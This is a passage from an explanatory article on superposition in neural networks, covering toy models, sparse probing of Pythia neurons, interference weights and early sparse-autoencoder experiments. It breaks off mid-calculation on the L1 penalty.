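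The parts of a small circuit found for one task may not mean the same thing elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this for single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule, as a short program, for when the weight matters. The rule passed if keeping the weight only at the positions it picked out restored at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping the weight only at the other positions restored at most 25%. A rule that picked out more than half of all positions failed automatically. The stricter version required a rule to pass reliably on ten further samples of text.

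| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short rule that held up. The drop from the first column to the second also resembles the BERT illusion. Testing Pythia only on the original text would have suggested that about one weight in eight was interpretable, when almost none were.

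The other recent attempt tackled the cost. Simon Schug of Princeton noted that earlier changes to make architectures interpretable had usually made models worse or harder to scale. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a very large pool of neurons and a small network that selects a few of them for each token. The neurons have no activation function of their own. Once the selection is made, the layer's output is just a weighted sum:

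$$\text{output} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\, w^{out}_i \,(w^{in}_i \cdot x)$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight that the selecting network gives to neuron $i$, and the two vectors $w$ are the neuron's input and output weights. The full layer adds several such sums, each over eight selected neurons. In the largest models, the layer used less than 0.1% of its parameters on any one token.

These models predicted text better than models with ordinary MLP layers given the same amount of computation, at every budget Schug tried and at sizes up to 4 billion parameters. Adding a conventional activation function to the neurons made the predictions worse. Schug measured computation in arithmetic operations, though, and current chips handle dense layers so efficiently that needing fewer operations may not shorten training.

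There is much less evidence on interpretability. It comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and it concerns the set of neurons the layer selects for each token rather than individual neurons. Similar tokens tended to get similar sets. Characters' names clustered together, for example, with pronouns nearby. Schug also took sentences such as "The turtle was" and replaced the selected set with one from a sentence about a different noun, which moved the prediction partway towards the other noun's adjective. These results make the selected sets a plausible unit of analysis, but they don't show whether individual neurons are less polysemantic than those in an ordinary MLP layer.

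## Small models built to show superposition

After the SoLU experiments, researchers had one piece of circumstantial evidence that language models use superposition. More evidence was hard to get from real models because nobody has a list of a language model's features, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves and training very small networks to store them. They could then see exactly where each network stored each feature.

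### The storage task

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. To estimate that feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds the bias $b_i$, and applies the ReLU. The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why the network can use the same matrix to compute $h$ and to recover the input. If the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the transpose $W^T$ would recover the input exactly, so it should work fairly well when they are nearly perpendicular.

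When the network doesn't store a feature, that feature's bias can supply its average value as a guess. For stored features, a slightly negative bias cancels small amounts of interference from other features.

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

This setup assumes that most real features are rarely active, that there are more of them than neurons, and that some are much more useful than others. The experiment can show what a network does if these assumptions hold, but not whether they hold.

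For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version without the ReLU. It kept the $m$ most important features, gave each a perpendicular direction and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but it stored more features as they became rarer. With five features and two dimensions, it stored two features when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly, and the less important features went into superposition first.

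### Feature benefit and interference

The linear network's loss shows why it never uses superposition. Adapting earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues wrote it, up to constants, as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum measures the loss from features the network doesn't represent. It shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1, and the paper calls this reduction the feature benefit. The second sum measures the loss from interference, which is zero only if the directions are perpendicular.

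With two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, $W$ is a pair of numbers. Storing only the first feature, with $W = [1, 0]$, gives a loss of 1 because the second feature is missing. Storing both as opposites, with $W = [1, -1]$, removes that loss but adds an interference loss of 1 in each direction, for a total of 2, so a linear network does better by dropping a feature.

With the ReLU, the interference term changes. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, its interference with feature $j$ costs

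$$I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

Two features that point in opposite directions have a dot product of −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Negative interference therefore adds no loss when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive interference too. As features become rarer, inputs with just one active feature account for more of the loss, so the ReLU helps more.

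### Two features in one dimension

We can calculate the full loss for this smallest case, including inputs where both features are active. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active.

With $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias, the network stores the difference $x_1 - x_2$. If the features have the values 0.8 and 0, it stores 0.8 and outputs 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If the values are 0 and 0.8, it stores −0.8 and again recovers both. But if the values are 0.8 and 0.3, it stores 0.5 and outputs 0.5 and 0, so both outputs are wrong by 0.3. Whenever both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two outputs together have an average squared error of 1/3. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which gives

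$$\text{cost of storing both} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The alternative is to keep the first feature and always guess the second one's average value, $p/2$. The cost is then the variance of the second feature:

$$\text{cost of keeping one} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Storing both features gives a lower loss than keeping one whenever $p$, the probability that each feature is active, is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.003 for storing both and about 0.031 for keeping one. At $p = 0.01$, keeping one gives about 100 times the loss of storing both.

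Dropping a feature adds error roughly in proportion to how often that feature occurs, while the error from superposition depends on how often two features occur together. This is why rarity matters so much. It also means that features that never occur together can share a dimension without adding error in this model, even if each is common.

The cutoff also depends on importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the same calculation shows that storing both is better only when $p$ is below 0.16. Otherwise, the errors that the second feature causes in the first outweigh the benefit of storing it.

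Elhage and colleagues mapped how networks with a single hidden dimension handle two features. They trained ten networks for each combination of rarity and importance, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The result resembled a phase diagram in physics, with separate regions in which the network ignored the second feature, stored the two features in opposite directions, or gave the second feature the whole dimension. In their calculation, the best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundaries because the loss of one arrangement overtakes that of another.

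Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the case without biases exactly and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found a "confused feature" solution, in which the two features share almost the same direction and the network outputs their average for both. For equally important features, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as keeping one feature and using a bias to guess the other. Without a bias, keeping one feature gives a loss of $p/3$, which probably explains why averaging did better in his analysis.

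Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Its own paper, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), used a slightly different toy model in which the researchers could calculate each feature's share of the available space from its rarity and importance.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

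With more dimensions, the networks produced regular geometric arrangements that nobody had designed. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator measures how much all the features, including feature $i$ itself, overlap with the direction of $W_i$. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the other two directions each have a dot product of −1/2 with the first, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

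| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The features clustered at these fractions, and the networks used opposite pairs over a wide range of feature rarity. Several of the shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. The resemblance is expected because, if every stored feature has the same length and importance, the feature benefit is fixed and the network can only spread the directions out to reduce interference.

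Elhage and colleagues suspected that much of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model. Even there, it became messier when they made one feature more common than the others, which stretched the pentagon, or made features occur together. The networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions when there was room, placed them side by side when there was less, and merged them into one direction when there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

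### Computing with features in superposition

The storage task leaves out much of what an MLP layer does. Its compressed vector $h$, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so the task can't show when neurons become monosemantic.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network with a ReLU hidden layer on a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature. Active features now ranged from −1 to 1. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A layer of 40 neurons can handle 20 features this way, but the task had 100. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before, so the twenty-first was only about 1% as important as the first.

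When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the same layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so they would look monosemantic to anyone who examined only their strongest activations.

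The researchers also worked out how some of the shared neurons work. In one example, a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2a - \tfrac{1}{2}b)$ for two features $a$ and $b$, then adds half its activation to the output for $a$ and twice its activation to the output for $b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the output for $a$ but a spurious 4 to the output for $b$. If $b$ is −1 and $a$ is 0, the activation is 1/2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the output for $b$ and only a spurious 1/4 to the output for $a$. Nearly all the interference therefore runs from $a$ to $b$. A second neuron cancels it by pushing the output for $b$ far below zero whenever $a$ is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

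This small result supports the paper's boldest hypothesis, that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, the useful units are the neurons of the imaginary larger network, and the physical neurons are where training happened to pack them. However, the absolute value is a very simple function, and Elhage and colleagues left open whether networks can do more complicated work this way. They also couldn't measure how much computation superposition adds, because making features rarer changes the task, so the losses aren't comparable.

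### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly because it was an obstacle to enumerative safety, the plan to rule out behaviour such as deception by listing every feature a model has. They expected the list to include features related to deception, since a model that understands people needs to represent it. They hoped to show that those features take no part in particular circuits, which they couldn't do with an incomplete list.

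Without superposition, one could list a layer's features by listing its neurons. If the layer had no privileged basis, one could still find a meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. Superposition also prevents this second method from working, because removing one feature's direction removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. More basic tools, such as checking for deception by comparing an activation vector's direction with those of known examples, become unreliable too, because unrelated features can have similar directions.

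They called any method that produces the full list a "solution to superposition", and described three ways to get one.

One option was to train models without superposition. This was easy in the toy networks, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. "Toy Models of Superposition" predicted a large increase in loss for language models, because so many of their features are extremely rare. For example, language models know about several of the paper's authors, although their names probably make up far fewer than one in a million tokens. Giving every such feature its own neuron would take an enormous layer.

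Models are limited by computation rather than by their number of neurons. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. The researchers thought superposition would probably stop being worthwhile if a model needed computation only for the neurons that fire. They also trained toy networks to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors). This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took alterations 80% as large as the inputs themselves.

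Another approach was to leave the model alone and find an overcomplete basis afterwards, which is the dictionary learning problem. This can't harm the model's performance, but the researchers listed several difficulties:

- Nobody would know how many features to look for.
- The features would be "virtual neurons", which are a step removed from the parts of the network that carry out the computation.
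- The calculation would be huge. For a large language model, it might start from a table of activations with millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and have to find a thousand times as many features as neurons.
- Whatever superposition training had produced would be fixed. Someone training a new model can rely on interference to discourage superposition, but someone decoding a finished model gets no such help.

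"Toy Models of Superposition" also suggested a hybrid approach, in which developers would train a model to have somewhat less superposition, or a more convenient form of it, and then decode what remained. A small reduction should barely hurt performance, because the loss is nearly flat around the level of superposition that training settles on.

Elhage and colleagues did not choose between these approaches, and thought all of them looked very difficult for large models. If anything, they leaned towards training. They said the most important practical question was how to control whether superposition occurs, and took the sharp boundaries in their phase diagrams as a sign that superposition could disappear entirely under the right conditions. Anthropic's later attempts to train monosemantic models ended that hope.

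*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a later Anthropic paper, credits the toy models with triggering the efforts to apply dictionary learning to superposition. The models gave researchers a reason to expect more features than neurons, and an artificial setting in which to test methods for finding them, but didn't show that dictionary learning would work. Bricken and colleagues later wrote that Anthropic had been exploring sparse autoencoders as only one of several parallel approaches, and credited Conjecture's researchers with concentrating on them.

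### Do real models behave like the toys?

Findings from a network with a few dozen hidden units and invented features may not apply to language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of the main results, which makes a bug unlikely but doesn't show that the findings hold in language models.

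"Toy Models of Superposition" supported its model by noting that it agrees with earlier observations of real networks. In the image model InceptionV1, the later layers have more polysemantic neurons, perhaps because high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges. In transformers, the first MLP layer is extremely polysemantic, perhaps because it distinguishes rare cases such as the word "die" in different languages. This support is fairly weak because the researchers already knew these facts, and an explanation based on rarity can fit opposite patterns in two kinds of network when nobody has measured how rare the features are. The paper listed that measurement as an open problem.

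A model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello provided a stricter test of the assumption that features are directions. Researchers including Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, had trained this transformer and could recover the state of each square from its activations with a small neural network, but not with a linear classifier, which ought to work if the features are directions. Chris Olah, another of the authors, suggested that the model might be using different features from the ones they had looked for. Neel Nanda then found that the model, which plays both sides, represents each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. A linear classifier could read this off, and changing the activations along those directions led the model to play moves that were legal on the altered board. This result supports the assumption more strongly than agreement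 with known facts would, because the prediction went against the evidence available at the time.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, May 2023) was the most direct search for superposition in real language models at that stage. The researchers studied seven openly available language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. The probes were sparse, meaning that each could use only a small number of neurons, $k$. The researchers trained them for more than 100 features, including the language of a passage, parts of speech and facts about people, and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1.

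To study superposition, they looked at 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something quite different from their separate parts. They found many neurons that fired on a particular compound but not when either word appeared with a different partner. On more varied text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Yet adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, because each neuron responds to a different set of phrases and "social security" is the one on which all three fire strongly.

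Compound words suit superposition unusually well. A token can complete "social security" or "prime factors" but not both, so their features are never active together, which was the problem case in the two-feature example. Compound words are also either present or absent, while the toy features could take any value between 0 and 1. Gurnee and colleagues pointed out that such continuous features are harder to pack, because a weakly active feature looks like interference from a strongly active one. A language model may therefore be able to pack compound-word features more tightly than the original toy model could pack its own.

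The weights of the Pythia models provided further evidence of superposition. In an idealised model of how neurons could detect phrases in superposition, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the Pythia models' MLP layers than in the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues did not count the features, though. The same observations could arise if there were no more features than neurons but the feature directions were rotated away from the neurons. To test this, they compared individual neurons with random directions in the same layer and found that the neurons were better at detecting compound words. A simple rotation would not give neurons that advantage. Their argument that features outnumber neurons is reasonable but rests on plausibility. For example, GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons,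 which they put at 5 million.

The same study also found neurons that seemed to be monosemantic, mostly in the middle layers. They responded to the general context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its loss on French text by 8% on average but barely changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, removing a single French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The toy models had also given dedicated neurons to the most important features, and knowing that a passage is in French helps predict every token in it.

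Gurnee and colleagues stressed that they could not prove that any neuron was monosemantic, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in their samples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. A feature may also need several neurons without being in superposition. For example, a model could represent living female footballers with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football", each interpretable on its own.

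They concluded that superposition matters for performance, and that attempts to remove it would probably either hide it or produce uncompetitive models. They also noted that most of the toy results concern storage, where the interference between two features is just their dot product. It was much less clear how interference behaves when neurons compute new features through a nonlinear function.

### Clusters and interference weights

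In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer transformer and found that related features had directions close together, contrary to the earlier idea that features spread out evenly, like electrons on a sphere. They thought the main reason was that related features have similar effects. For example, a feature for digits in base64 text and one for its other characters predict nearly the same next tokens, so similar directions are useful. They also suggested that some features might form continuous families with no definite number of members, in which case there might be no answer to how many features a model has.

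Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that the original toy network produces clusters by itself if it trains on more realistic data. They replaced the invented features with 10,000 common words, recording which of them appeared in each chunk of text from Wikipedia. The network used patterns in how words occur together. It gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so a passage that mentions December raises the estimate for Christmas. This interference helps because the higher estimate is usually correct. The months also formed a circle, as other researchers had found in real language models.

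Clusters were clearest when the network had to compress the 10,000 words into 200 dimensions. They weakened at 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This penalty favors solutions that rely on correlations, because their squared weights add up to only about the number of dimensions, while storing every feature separately at full length requires a total of roughly the number of features. The network could still use the ReLU to remove any remaining harmful interference. Elhage and colleagues had seen a hint of this clustering when their networks placed correlated features side by side, but their main experiments assumed independent features, whereas words are correlated.

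Another revision is a bigger problem for the plan to list every feature. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, went back to the matrix $W^T W$ and read its entries as the strength of the connection from each feature to each output. The network's task is only to copy each feature, so ideally every feature would connect to its own output and nothing else. In the two-feature example, the matrix is

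$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s on the diagonal copy the features. The −1 entries exist only because the features share a dimension, and Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights. Interference weights should also appear between any two layers with features in superposition. Even with a perfect list of features, a great many connections between them would then serve no purpose.

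To see what interference weights look like, Olah and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were large in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared features from two language models, so interference weights probably occur in real models too.

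In real models, some interference weights are as large as useful weights, so researchers can't separate the two by ignoring every weight below some threshold. A more reliable test is to remove a weight and see whether the loss gets worse, but the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Estimates that take less compute, such as a weight's average effect on the features it connects to, worked fairly well in the toy networks.

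Olah and colleagues called the note preliminary and asked readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. Still, they thought interference weights might be the main obstacle to understanding how a model works in general, rather than on one particular input. The safety argument from 2022 depended on showing that certain features take no part in certain circuits. With interference weights, almost every feature has some connection to almost every other, so the argument would also require showing which connections can safely be ignored. They thought interference weights probably matter less for alignment than useful weights do, but they were not fully convinced. Interference weights do affect the model's behavior, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples. In the original toy networks, vulnerability to such examples more than tripled as superposition formed.

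## Testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic data

"Toy Models of Superposition" had proposed decoding a finished model as one way to deal with superposition, but had not tested the idea. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture tried it with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns a dictionary by being trained to reproduce activation vectors. They first made artificial activations from directions they had chosen, so they could check whether the autoencoder found them. It did, which slightly surprised them, but the results on a real language model were much less clear.

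### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input is an activation vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, and the output is an approximation of the same vector. Between them is a hidden layer with one unit for each entry in the dictionary, usually many more than $n$. In Conjecture's version,

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,c$$

The encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds a bias to each result and applies the ReLU. Each output $c_i$ is the strength of dictionary feature $i$ on this input. The decoder then multiplies each strength by the matching column of $W_d$ and adds up the results, so the columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions.

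Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\alpha$, which discourages the use of many features at once. Halving every strength and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the researchers fixed the length of every column at 1.

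The encoder's weights usually differ from the dictionary directions. In the earlier example with two neurons, academic citations had the direction (1, 0), Korean text (0, 1) and HTTP requests (0.6, 0.8). A unit with encoder weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the citation direction, −0.75 for Korean text and 0 for HTTP requests, so after the ReLU it responds only to citations.

Without help from the bias, no encoder weights can give a positive output for HTTP requests and zero or less for both citations and Korean text, because the HTTP direction lies between the other two. Slower dictionary learning methods can handle this case because they search for the best combination of features separately for each input. The autoencoder gives up some of this ability for speed. The limitation should matter less in hundreds of dimensions, where a feature will rarely lie between just two others.

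The ReLU also prevents negative strengths, so two properties that point in opposite directions need two dictionary entries. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a design in which one entry can represent both.

### Low error without the right directions

An autoencoder can reproduce its input perfectly without finding any true features. For example, if the activations have 256 dimensions and the dictionary has 512 entries, the entries could be the positive and negative directions of each coordinate axis. One unit would record a coordinate when it is positive and another when it is negative, so the reconstruction error would be zero on any data.

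The L1 penalty is much larger for the axis dictionary than for the true one. If a single feature is active with strength 1, the strengths add up to 1 in the true dictionary but to about 13 in the axis dictionary, because a random direction in 256 dimensions has a small component along almost every axis.

Even with the penalty, the true directions may not give the lowest loss. For example, if two perpendicular features always appear together, each with strength 1, representing them separately adds 2 to the sum of the strengths. A single direction halfway between them reproduces the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the autoencoder would achieve a lower loss by merging them.

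The Conjecture researchers and others they had spoken to thought it plausible that an autoencoder would reconstruct its inputs well but miss the true features. They cited a textbook proof by Wright and Ma that minimising the L1 penalty can recover the right feature strengths, but this proof covers the easier problem in which the feature directions are already known. They also cited 2022 work by Whittington and colleagues, who showed that autoencoders find the true features under certain constraints, including sparse and non-negative activations.

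### Data with known features

To make the synthetic data, the researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features. Each data point was a weighted sum of a few features, 5 on average, with each weight chosen randomly between 0 and 1.

They also tried to imitate two properties of real features. Some features were much more common than others, with probabilities that fell exponentially down the list. The probabilities were also correlated, so some features tended to be likely at the same time. This is a fairly weak form of correlation because, as Sharkey agreed when a reader asked, each feature occurs independently of the others once the probabilities are set.

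An autoencoder can learn the features in any order, so the researchers needed a score that ignores order. They used mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature $f_j$, it takes the cosine similarity with the closest learned direction $d_i$, and then averages over all $N$ true features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i\,\cos(d_i, f_j)$$

If the three true directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder learns (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), the first two features have exact matches and score 1. The closest match to the third is (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96, so the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is about 0.99. If the autoencoder learned only the two axes, the third feature would still score 0.8 and the MMCS would be 0.93, despite the missing feature. The score stays this high because the example has only two dimensions. In 256 dimensions,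 the closest of 512 unrelated directions to a missing feature would have a similarity of only about 0.2, so a high MMCS requires learning most of the features.

The score depends only on the best match for each true feature, so a dictionary that contains every feature plus a thousand duplicates or meaningless directions still gets a perfect score. The researchers acknowledged this limitation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests, instead matches learned directions to true features one to one, and separately measures what fraction of the learned directions correspond to distinct features.

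### Recovery across penalties and dictionary sizes

With a dictionary of exactly the right size, the autoencoder recovered the true features when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Lower coefficients left too many units active at once, and higher ones left too few. Adding noise to the inputs instead of using a penalty also recovered the features, but slightly less accurately and over a narrower range of settings.

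Dictionary size mattered even less. With the coefficient fixed at 0.1, recovery was almost complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, and MMCS declined only slowly beyond that. This eased one of the difficulties the toy models paper had listed, which was that researchers don't know how many features to look for. If a dictionary that is too large still contains the right features, they can make it larger than they expect to need and accept the extra computation.

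Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalty coefficients, so researchers would have to search over both settings together. A reader found this odd, since adding useless entries shouldn't change the best penalty, and asked whether the loss was being scaled by the dictionary's size. It was, because the code averaged the entries' strengths instead of adding them up. A typical data point has strengths that total about 2.5, which averages to 0.005 over 512 entries but only 0.0006 over 4,096. Making the dictionary eight times larger therefore made the penalty eight times weaker, and the coefficient had to rise to compensate.

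Sharkey first defended this choice as a way to keep the two settings independent, but later called it "pretty silly" because it had made good settings harder to find. The choice also means that other researchers can't directly reuse the range of 0.03 to 0.3 in autoencoders that add up the strengths.

### Three checks for when the truth is unknown

MMCS can be computed only when the true features are known, so the researchers also proposed three signs of a good dictionary that they could measure in a language model.

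The simplest way to choose the dictionary size was to look for dead features, meaning hidden units that never activate. In the synthetic data, there were almost none when the dictionary had no more entries than there were true features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the sparsity penalty too high. One could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead features began to appear.

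The loss gave a second sign that the autoencoder had recovered the features. As the penalty coefficient rose, the reconstruction error barely changed over one range, then jumped suddenly. The L1 term had a similar flat range before dropping to zero, at which point no units activated. The autoencoder had recovered the features where the two flat ranges overlapped. The reconstruction error alone was not enough to identify recovery, because it was also low when the penalty was too weak and the learned directions were wrong. The researchers combined the two losses into one score, but the right dictionary size was hard to judge from that score.

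The last check compared dictionaries of different sizes, using MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. The researchers reasoned that there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but "only one way to be right", so two dictionaries should agree only if both have found the true features. In the synthetic data, agreement was high around the right settings.

However, two dictionaries can agree even when one is incomplete. If autoencoders learn the most common features first, a larger dictionary will contain everything in a smaller one, so the two will agree closely even though the smaller one lacks most of the rarer features. Two autoencoders could also make the same mistake, such as merging the same pair of correlated features. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the dictionaries are correct, although disagreement is still good evidence that something is wrong.

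### A six-layer language model

The researchers then applied the method to the MLP activations of a small transformer that they had trained on Wikipedia. It had 31 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. (Bricken and colleagues later described it as a one-layer transformer, but Conjecture's own report says six.)

None of the three checks behaved as it had on the synthetic data. In the second MLP layer, which the researchers took as representative, even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 entries, had no dead features. The combined loss had no clear peaks to indicate the right settings. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, so autoencoders of different sizes were learning largely different features. An Anthropic researcher commented that they had run into similar trouble, with the loss showing a clear bend on synthetic data but not on real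 data.

Conjecture's researchers listed several possible reasons why their results on real activations differed from those on synthetic data. Their dictionaries might still have been too small or not trained for long enough. Real activations might be noisy, or a real feature might be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one. The synthetic data might also have been unrealistic. For example, its features could have negative coordinates, whereas MLP activations are mostly positive. Readers added that the synthetic data had only twice as many features as dimensions, a very favourable ratio, and that real features probably differ in scale much more than the synthetic ones did.

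If the lack of dead features meant that the dictionary was still too small, the layer would contain over 100,000 features, or about 400 for each of the model's 256 dimensions. The researchers called this "very weak, tentative evidence", and there was already reason to doubt it. In the model's first layer, dead features had appeared in dictionaries of around 10,000 entries, and the researchers suspected that they would have appeared in the larger ones too with more training. An undertrained dictionary can lack dead features because its unnecessary features have not yet stopped activating.

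Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number, because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats. The number mattered because it implied an enormous amount of computation. The autoencoders were already many times larger than the MLP layers they were decomposing, and at that ratio, decomposing a large model could require more computation than training it. At the end of 2022, the researchers, who had done more than any other group to show that sparse autoencoders could work, were seriously considering building models without superposition instead, an approach they wrote looked "increasingly attractive".

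Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then reported more encouraging results in *Minor sparse coding update*, released in April 2023. The work, done in January and February, used a much smaller model. The model still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and the MLP layer they studied had 64 neurons. They also made the synthetic data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and dropped the check based on the loss. The other two checks now gave much more similar results on the synthetic data and the language model.

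They tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. They blamed the earlier mismatch on severely undertrained autoencoders. This is plausible, but they had also changed the model and the synthetic data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Some features seemed to respond to a single pattern, such as Greek letters, decimal points in inequalities, or the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But the researchers marked 6 of the 31 features in a random sample as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both "Eqs" (equations) and fragments of words about the brain. Several others also look mixed, such as one for both the word "parking" and the token "Im".

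Sharkey and colleagues chose these labels by looking at the text that activated each feature most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown with BERT that even random directions can look meaningful when judged this way. Sharkey and colleagues had not yet compared the dictionary with neurons and random directions, but they listed this as a next step.

In June 2023, Cunningham and Smith reproduced the synthetic results, including the recovery of the true features and the pattern of dead ones, which made it unlikely that the original finding came from a bug. Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, they also released their own, giving other researchers something to build on.

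### Why the L1 penalty underestimates features

Sharkey also came to think that the L1 penalty makes an autoencoder systematically underestimate how strongly features are active. A reader worked out the simplest case. Suppose that the autoencoder has one feature, whose true strength is 2, and that the penalty coefficient is 1. If it reports a strength of $x$, its loss is

$$(2 - x)^2 + x$$

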